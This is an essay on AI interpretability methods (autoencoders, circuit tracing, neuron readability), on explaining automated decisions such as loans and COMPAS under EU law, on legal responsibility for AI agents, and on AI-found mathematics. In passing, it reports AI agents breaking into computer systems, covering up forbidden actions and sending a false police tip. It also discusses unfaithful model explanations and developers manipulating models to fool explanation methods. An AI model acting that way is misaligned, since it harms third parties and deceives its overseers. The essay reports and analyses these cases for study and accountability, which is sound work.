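A sparse autoencoder is a way to look around without a question in mind. The obvious alternative is to read the neurons one by one, but Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The famous example is a neuron in an image model, Inception v1, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over several of them. An autoencoder tries to undo this:

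1. Record the activations of one layer over a very large amount of text.
2. Train a second, small network to turn each list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild *x* from *f*. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, a common form of the training minimises |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ∑*f*ᵢ. The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many entries at once. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two.
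3. Treat each entry of *f* as a "feature". Read the passages that activate it most strongly and give it a label, such as "legal language".
4. Turn the feature up or down, rebuild the activations and see whether the model's output changes as the label predicts.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this with Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B and changed its output in meaningful ways. The fourth step matters most, because people easily find a theme in any set of passages. A useful control is to train another autoencoder on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The usual summary scores often fail to distinguish learned features from artefacts.

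Two autoencoders trained on the same model can also produce different lists of features, depending on their size, the value of λ and the random numbers they start from. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lists this lack of a single correct set of features as a known weakness of the method. A larger autoencoder tends to split one concept into many narrow features. A narrow feature can also take over part of a broader one, so that the broader one covers something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and, using a related tool, found no feature that was active on all twelve. So if a researcher reports that a model has no feature for some concept, the autoencoder may have split that concept across several features.

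### Circuit tracing

An autoencoder shows which features are active but not how one leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed circuit tracing to try to follow the whole computation from prompt to answer.

1. *Build a substitute.* The researchers train a "cross-layer transcoder", which predicts what each layer of neurons will output from what goes into it. Like an autoencoder, it works through features that are mostly inactive. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.
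2. *Correct it for one prompt.* They add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the original, and copy the attention patterns from the original. On this prompt, the two now give exactly the same output.
3. *Calculate the influences.* The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting them. These influences add up to the second feature's total input, so each one has a definite share.
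4. *Prune.* Removing the minor features typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. *Group and label* the features that remain, by hand.
6. *Intervene in the original model.* Change a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The error terms force the match in the second step, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Confirmation has to come from the last step. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, along with a more direct path. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is persuasive because the graph predicted that particular wrong answer, whereas almost any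 damage to a network will produce *some* wrong answer.

The researchers also described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom that fits the rival diagnosis of gallbladder trouble. This was a textbook case, and they don't think it shows that doctors can rely on the method.

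### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The case of mental addition, mentioned earlier as an example of a misleading explanation, is the clearest one because anyone can work out what the right features should do. Haiku calculated the sum along parallel routes:

- *Rough size.* Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- *Last digit.* Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for that pair of endings, and then to one for a sum ending in 5.

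The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model's own explanation was that it had carried the 1. When the researchers traced the answer in the conversation containing this explanation, they found the same features as before and no sign of carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped its ability to add by adjusting the weights. The explanation correctly described a way to add, though not the one the model used.

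Ameisen and colleagues tested the traced routes by reversing the features for the ending 6. The model confidently answered 98, with the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. If the model were doubling the remaining digit, reversing the features for the ending 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but it answered 91. The model therefore seems to process the rough size and the last digit separately, but the doubling explanation doesn't hold up.

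The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text with no explicit sum, just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year of publication, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This result is better evidence for the feature's label than another explicit sum would have been.

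### What tracing misses

These are successes that the researchers picked out. They are frank about the rest:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which tracing gave satisfying insight | About a quarter of those tried |
| Error in the substitute's copy of Haiku's activations | 21.7% |
| How often a substitute, left uncorrected, chose the same next token | 50%, for a small 18-layer model |
| Time to understand one graph | 1–2 hours, plus any follow-up tests |

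The first figure is a judgement by the method's inventors. The third comes from prompts on which the small model was right but less than 80% confident, so ordinary text would probably give a better result.

The method's largest gap is that it copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, and sometimes the explanation for an output lies in those patterns. When the researchers asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified that option. When a request for malicious software was written in jumbled letters, nearly everything in the graph was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

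The choice of substitute can also change the explanation. When the small model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute with separate features for each layer gave a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed these into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason to distrust it. In a toy network whose workings the researchers knew, a cross-layer transcoder could represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of single steps. It matched the network's behaviour but did not show how the network produced it. Training can encourage this because it penalises using many features.

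Circuit analysis is also labour-intensive. Anthropic estimates that each circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and each graph explains the choice of one token. At two hours each, the graphs for a 5,000-token chain of thought would take 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Researchers need to explain only the tokens that matter, but they must first decide which those are.

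A confirmed circuit for deception would give an auditor important evidence, but finding none would be only weak evidence that none exists. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety.

### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers developed autoencoders and transcoders because they thought that neurons were unreadable. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped establish that view, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was wrong. If he is right, much of the error in these substitutes is avoidable.

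Cammarata went back to the original image model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. The model's last layer had seemed hopelessly mixed up, but when he retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

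For language models, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the open-weight Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He argues that many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's original function expands. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

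In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% figure isn't directly comparable, because the models, tools and criteria all changed. He also says the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

Earlier work supports part of the argument. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly on neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders substantially better than neurons on all their measures, though they too expected graphs of raw neurons to be useful.

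*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

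*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a person can know what every part of a machine does and still not know how the whole machine works.

The number of parts involved therefore matters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. They tested sparsity on one Qwen model that activates only some blocks of neurons for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active blocks, or 7.8%, raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

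In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many per token. Even if each of those neurons is readable, following what hundreds of thousands of them do together is a separate problem. Neurons seem easier to interpret than earlier pessimism suggested, but calling them "already clean" is an overstatement.

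Neurons have the practical advantage of requiring no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. For an auditor with one specific question and some labelled data, a probe is still the sensible first choice.

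### Anthropic's change of priorities

Ten days after Shone and Dunlap published, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its priorities over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now has more modest aims than fully explaining how models work: it wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens.

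Lindsey gives two practical reasons. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the company expects to learn less from the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

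Two of the best-placed groups in the field still study the insides of models, but complete reverse engineering is no longer their main goal. This suggests that auditors can't count on having it in the next few years.

### What outsiders can repeat

Outside groups have done more to rebuild the tracing method than to replicate its findings. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for open-weight models, two months after the original papers (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). It computes and displays the graph for a prompt, and users can test the graph by changing features. The library supports small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs. EleutherAI wrote a separate library.

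Sharing the trained substitutes saves other groups considerable money. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on an H100 chip takes about 210 hours for a Gemma model with 2 billion weights (about $420 at $2 an hour) and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion (about $7,700). Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides trained autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma models, and its second version extends this to Gemma 3. Researchers also share simpler tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts represented in a model's middle layers. They released the code and an online demonstration on an open Qwen model.

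A working tool can still give wrong explanations, so it helps to test it on a mechanism that is already understood. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* takes this approach. The addition result has similar, indirect support. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their own 18-layer model, and noted that Nikankin and colleagues had already described language models adding numbers using a "bag of heuristics" based on size and last digits.

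Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, because its weights are private. Someone with access to the model could ask it to add 36 and 59 and then explain its method, but this would check only the half of the finding that concerns the model's explanation, not its internal computation. Readers can also inspect the published graphs and dispute their labels. But they would need the weights to reverse the features for the ending 6 and see whether 98 comes out, or to find out how often the method fails on prompts Anthropic didn't choose.

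The evidence in the neuron dispute also comes largely from open models, which is why inneratom-ai could test a company's claim within three weeks of its publication. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on closed models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

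Researchers can use probes, autoencoders and tracing with open weights alone, but the weights show only the finished network. Cammarata claims that some neurons grow from "iy" to "do it yourself" during training. Testing this on a language model without training a new one requires intermediate checkpoints, which Ai2 published for Olmo 3 but Moonshot withheld for Kimi K3.

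## Explaining an automated decision to the person affected

A person refused a loan usually has only a letter to go on, and can't run probes or trace circuits in the model. Suppose a lender computes a score as 0.05 × income (in thousands) minus 1 for each missed payment, and approves loans for scores of at least 1. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the lender refuses her. What the letter should tell her depends on the purpose of the explanation.

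### Why explain at all

A letter explaining a lender's decision to one applicant is a poor way to catch errors and bias, though people often say that explanations catch both. The applicant may find a wrong fact in her file, but she can't tell from the letter whether the lender refuses women more often than men with the same record. To find that out, an auditor has to compare many decisions, and what happened afterwards, across groups.

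Explanations also let people contest decisions, but only if they give the facts the lender used and some idea of which ones mattered. In 2017, Rebecca Wexler described in the *New York Times* how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent prison record, after a program called COMPAS rated him high-risk. He found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't show how much it had affected his score, because the company that made COMPAS kept the calculation secret. Even with a full explanation, an applicant needs someone with the power to change the result.

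Suppose a lender's automated system correctly refuses a woman a loan, and nothing she could say would change the decision. Many people think the lender still owes her reasons out of respect, because she can understand a rule, object to it, and plan her life around it. On this view, the explanation must be true and in terms she can follow, but it need not be complete. A kind letter with an invented reason would not meet this standard, even if it made her feel better.

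The argument from public accountability concerns the rule rather than the individual applicant. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that democratic accountability depends on decisions that people can explain and contest. Voters need to know who set the threshold at 1, what it was meant to achieve and whether anyone checked that it did. In the visa case, the Dutch algorithm register gave a little of this information, but nothing about the applicant's own refusal. The argument is stronger for a visa office than for a private lender, because the lender's customers can go elsewhere.

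### A simple model or a separate explanation

A decision-maker can use an interpretable model, such as the loan rule, or a complicated one with a post-hoc explanation added. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She wrote that a separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is wrong.

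Rudin also denied that simple models are generally less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and income, she found that careful work usually makes simple models as accurate as complex ones. Her main example was COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later criminal records for several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups. Both had figures to support them:

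| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS had rated higher-risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS had rated lower-risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those rated higher-risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |

"Reoffended" here means that police or prosecutors recorded a new offence within two years, which is not the same as committing one.

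The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two sides could both be right. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher-risk is then

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If both groups had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%, the reoffending rates in the table would produce an FPR of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white ones. So no scoring method can equalise all three measures unless the underlying rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have settled which measure matters most. ProPublica found the disparity without the formula, using scores and outcomes from public records.

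The COMPAS formula would have helped to identify the *cause* of the disparity. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that race still helped to predict them after accounting for age, criminal history and later offences. Rudin considers this a faulty post-hoc explanation, because the use of race in ProPublica's model doesn't establish that COMPAS uses it, and COMPAS seemed to treat age in a way that ProPublica's model couldn't capture. Neither side could prove its point without the formula.

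Rudin's alternative is a one-sentence rule that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Florida data, this was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 100 questions. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found a similar result with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Rudin's rule can be criticised for treating young men more harshly than young women, but anyone who reads it can see this and object.

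For loans, parole and benefits, whoever wants to use a complicated model should have to justify it. Rudin's case is weaker for photographs, recordings and free text, which can't be reduced to a short list of meaningful facts. Simple models also become harder to understand as they grow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what various models would predict and how changing the input would change the prediction. People did worse the more operations a model needed, so a scorecard with 200 entries is interpretable mainly in theory.

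### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a result among the facts that went into it. One popular method, LIME, makes many slight changes to an applicant's details and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. Another, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for sharing out winnings. It starts from a typical applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, and records how much each swap changes the score. The order of the swaps can affect these amounts, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

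For a formula that only adds things up, the order doesn't matter, and a fact's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. If the average applicant has an income of 40 and half a missed payment, the average score is 1.5. The refused applicant is one point below it:

- income: 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5
- missed payments: −1 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.5

The two facts count equally. But the lender could also compare her with the average *successful* applicant, who might have an income of 60 and 0.2 missed payments. Income then contributes −1.5 and missed payments −0.8, so income becomes the main reason. Neither calculation is wrong. If the lender writes that the reason was "mainly your income", the explanation is therefore incomplete unless the lender also names the comparison group, and even then she won't know what would have got her the loan.

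### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017 to explain decisions without describing the model's internal workings. The refused applicant scored 0.5 and needed 1. She would have been approved with an income of 40, which would have raised her score to 2 − 1 = 1, or with no missed payment, which would have raised it to 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

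For a complicated model, a computer searches for the smallest change that works. It looks for an altered applicant *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *f* is the model's score, *y* the score needed and *d* the distance from the real applicant *x*. Increasing λ makes the search care more about reaching the required score. Someone has to choose *d*, which means deciding how many thousands of income are as big a change as one missed payment. No mathematical fact settles that.

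Rudin's objection about fidelity mostly doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because they don't approximate the model. Anyone with access to the model can enter an income of 40 and see whether the loan is approved. However, a counterfactual can be true and still leave out what matters.

The applicant's two counterfactuals have different uses. The one about the missed payment is poor advice because she can't undo a missed payment, but if she actually paid on time, she can use it to contest the refusal. The income figure gives her a target, as long as the rule doesn't change. If the lender raises the threshold to 1.25 while she looks for a better job, she will need an income of 45.

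The lender also chooses which counterfactual to send. Suppose the rule secretly takes off another half point for living in a certain district. An applicant from there with an income of 40 and one missed payment would score 0.5. The lender could truthfully tell her that an income of 50 would have been enough, and she would never learn that her district had lowered her score. A regulator should ask for the counterfactuals that the lender would rather not send, starting with those that change the applicant's sex, race or address.

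A developer could interfere with the explanations. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) describes a developer who finds bias in a model and, instead of fixing it, retrains the model to hide the bias from the explanation method. In the paper's experiments, leading methods were vulnerable to this, and the models lost little accuracy. A regulator who sees only the altered model and its explanations might notice nothing. Bias is harder to hide from direct tests of the altered model, because a model that still treats two groups differently has to do so in its decisions.

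### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Many institutions put a human reviewer between the model and the applicant and expect an explanation to help the reviewer spot mistakes. The best-known test of this idea, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), had discouraging results. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some people saw the model's formula, and the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

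People who saw the two-fact formula understood the model better, as they were best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions when that would have helped them. The researchers also deliberately included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't.

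The likely reason is information overload, with people too busy reading the formula to notice the odd apartment. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual layouts, the difference essentially disappeared. People in the formula groups also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model's. A visa office could easily adopt both remedies by having officials record a provisional view before the software shows its recommendation, and by having the software flag unusual cases.

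Later studies have mostly found that explanations persuade people more than they inform them. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found an exception in maze puzzles, where explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking the answer much easier than solving the puzzle. The right test for any explanation given to a reviewer therefore seems to be whether it makes the decision much easier to check. "Refused because of one missed payment on 3 March" passes because the reviewer can look up that date, while a bar chart showing how twenty factors contributed probably fails.

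Language models make the problem worse because their explanations are fluent. In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

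### When a language model decides

Suppose a visa office uses a language model to read applications and recommend decisions. If an official asks why it recommended refusing someone, the model will give a sensible explanation. But it writes that explanation after making the recommendation, and like a chain of thought, the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its recommendation. The office can test the model's explanations by telling it that it recommended approving an application when it had recommended refusal, and asking why. If the model explains the false approval just as smoothly, the office shouldn't use its explanations in letters to applicants.

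Counterfactual tests still work because they rely on the model's behavior rather than its account of itself. The office has to run each version of an application many times because the output varies. For example, the model might refuse the original application in 40 of 50 runs, the same application with the missing proof of income added in 5, and the original with only the applicant's name changed from a woman's to a man's in 28.

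The letter can then truthfully say that the missing proof probably decided the case. But changing the name also lowered the refusal rate from 80% to 56%, a drop of 24 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, and the model's own paragraph would probably not mention this. Because one application proves little about the system as a whole, an auditor would repeat the name test on several hundred.

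A better design is to have the language model extract facts from the bank statements, such as income and the number of missed payments, and have a published rule make the decision. The model will still make mistakes, but they will be factual ones, such as a misread salary, which the applicant can see and correct. Where the decision calls for judgement that nobody can write down as a rule, the office should probably have a person decide, and give that person's reasons.

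### The double standard

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues objected to much of this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019). People let a judge explain a decision by what she believed and wanted to achieve, without asking how her brain produced it, though those reasons may not be what moved her. Zerilli and colleagues want people to judge machines by the same standard, and consider demands for more detail unrealistic.

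There is good evidence that people can misreport the reasons for their own decisions. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair by nearly four to one, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Language models that favoured a particular answer position in multiple-choice tests explained their answers in much the same way.

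So the objection succeeds against anyone who rejects a machine merely because its inner workings are obscure, but it doesn't follow that people and machines should be held to the same standard. A biased loan officer affects her own customers, and a colleague may decide differently, while one model may score every applicant in the country. A model is also easier to test. In an afternoon, an auditor can run the same case through it fifty times, changing only the defendant's name, which nobody can do with a judge. It is reasonable to ask for a stricter check when it takes little effort and the errors spread further. Where machines are easier to examine than people, the standard for people may be too low.

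### Seeing without understanding

In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that seeing inside a system isn't enough to understand it, and that people who do understand it may still lack the power to change it. An organisation can bury the important facts in a mass of disclosures, or shift oversight onto individuals without the time or training for it. Ananny and Crawford wanted people to look *across* a system, at the institutions and staff who run it, as well as inside it.

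The apartment experiments support the first part of this. The second part is also right about loan letters, since an applicant who fully understands her refusal may have no one to complain to. That is a reason to add powers, such as a right of appeal, but not to withhold the explanation. Rodríguez lacked the calculation as well as the power, and without the calculation he could not show that the error mattered.

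### Gaming and trade secrets

Lenders worry that applicants who know the scoring rule will game it. Whether this is bad depends on what the rule rewards. An applicant who pays her bills on time to get a better score is doing what the lender wants. If the rule rewarded something irrelevant and easy to change, such as applying from an expensive phone, people would buy or borrow the phone and the score would stop predicting repayment. In that case, the lender's fear of gaming is a sign that its rule is fragile. Fraud detection is an exception, because some of the people reading the explanation are fraudsters. Even then, an agency can tell an honest person which transaction caused a problem without publishing its thresholds.

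Companies also say that explanations would give away trade secrets, and in the simplest cases they are right. The refused applicant learns that with one missed payment she would have needed an income of 40. A friend with no missed payments learns that 20 would have been enough. If they guess that each missed payment adds the same amount, they can work out that the required income is 20 plus 20 for each missed payment. But a rule this simple is unlikely to be valuable, and reconstructing a model with hundreds of inputs would take far more letters, so the risk falls as models get more complicated.

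In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing even though defendants couldn't inspect how they were calculated, as long as the judges were warned about the scores' limits. Limited access also makes it easier for developers to misrepresent how well their systems work, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process*. A company can show a secret model to a court or regulator without publishing it, as it can with raw reasoning.

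### The right to an explanation in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily, so a scoring agency can't avoid responsibility just because its client makes the final decision.

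The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, which made the refusal particularly hard to understand. The Court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the ruling:

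- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.
- A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't exclude such information as a rule.

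The second point amounts to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court doesn't make it compulsory. A good letter to the refused loan applicant would say that the lender used her income and payment record, that each missed payment cancels out 20 of income, and that she would have passed with an income of 40 or a clean record. The words "actually applied" matter most for language models, because a plausible explanation that the model writes afterwards can't be assumed to describe the procedure actually applied unless somebody has checked it.

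Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer (the organisation using the system) for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a visa officer follows a system's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

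The right under Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus changed the Act's timetable in July 2026, but according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the August date covers every remaining provision that the Omnibus did not postpone. For Annex III systems, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the postponed provisions as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

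The AI Act's right to an explanation may be hard to use before December 2027. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk for this purpose. The duty on developers to give deployers the information they need for an explanation has been postponed too. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design changes significantly. Anyone refused a loan in 2026 is better off relying on the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated. Deployers would still be unwise to assume that they have until December 2027, since SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against reading the Omnibus as a blanket extension.

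### Unreadable agents and legal responsibility

Courts also want reasons when an AI system has done something unlawful. In *Suspicious Minds* (November 2026), O'Keefe and Winter argued that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that developers must not improve capabilities in ways that make their systems harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents from that year, in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days breaking into computers belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face and to OpenAI, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

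Such cases are awkward for the law because much of it depends on what somebody knew or intended. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. If no human did, an investigator will want to know whether the agent was following a careless instruction, mistook a barrier for a fault, or recognised the barrier and went around it. The first would suggest that the user is responsible, and the last that the developer who trained the agent is. The agent's reasoning can help the investigator distinguish these possibilities if it is readable, but not if it is latent.

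One proposal is to treat an agent's act as illegal whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. LawAI, a research institute, discusses this "fictive approach" and notes that offences with a mental element may need new doctrine. The comparison works well enough for trespass but poorly for fraud, where the court has to decide what the agent believed. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had earlier argued in *Law-Following AI* for designing agents to obey human laws. A developer that can't read an agent's reasoning will also find it harder to check that the design worked.

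Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the difficulty is largely imaginary. In their view, courts have always inferred legal intent from conduct or assigned it for practical reasons, so it was never a description of anyone's inner states. Courts don't look inside a company to find its state of mind, for example. They can attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people behind it.

Gervais and Nay are probably right about compensation, since the law can make a developer or user pay for what an agent does without deciding what went on inside it, as it makes employers pay for what their staff do. Discrimination claims based on effects can rely on statistics, as ProPublica's analysis did. Winter and O'Keefe's argument is stronger where the penalty depends on blame, or where a court must divide blame between a user and a developer who accuse each other. Readable reasoning won't always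 settle such a case, because it can be unfaithful, so a court should check it against the record of what the agent did. That is possible only if somebody kept both, and in most of these cases the company under investigation holds the logs.

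## Publishing a scientific result found by AI

In 2026, publishing results found by AI caused the most trouble in mathematics. Mathematics should be the easiest science in which to publish such results, because a reader can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or how they thought of it. But AI companies produced correct proofs of famous conjectures faster than anyone could read them, and mathematicians realized they expected much more from a publication than correctness.

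### The dispute of 2026

Mathematicians first attempted to set common rules in the Leiden Declaration of 2 June, which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. Many of them were still absorbing OpenAI's announcement that AI had solved the unit distance problem, a famous geometry question, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) asked authors to disclose the tools and computing they had used, in a separate section of each paper. They also asked authors to search for the earlier work behind an AI system's ideas, and to admit in print when they cannot find the source. Under the declaration, only the human authors are responsible for correctness. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600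 people signed it.

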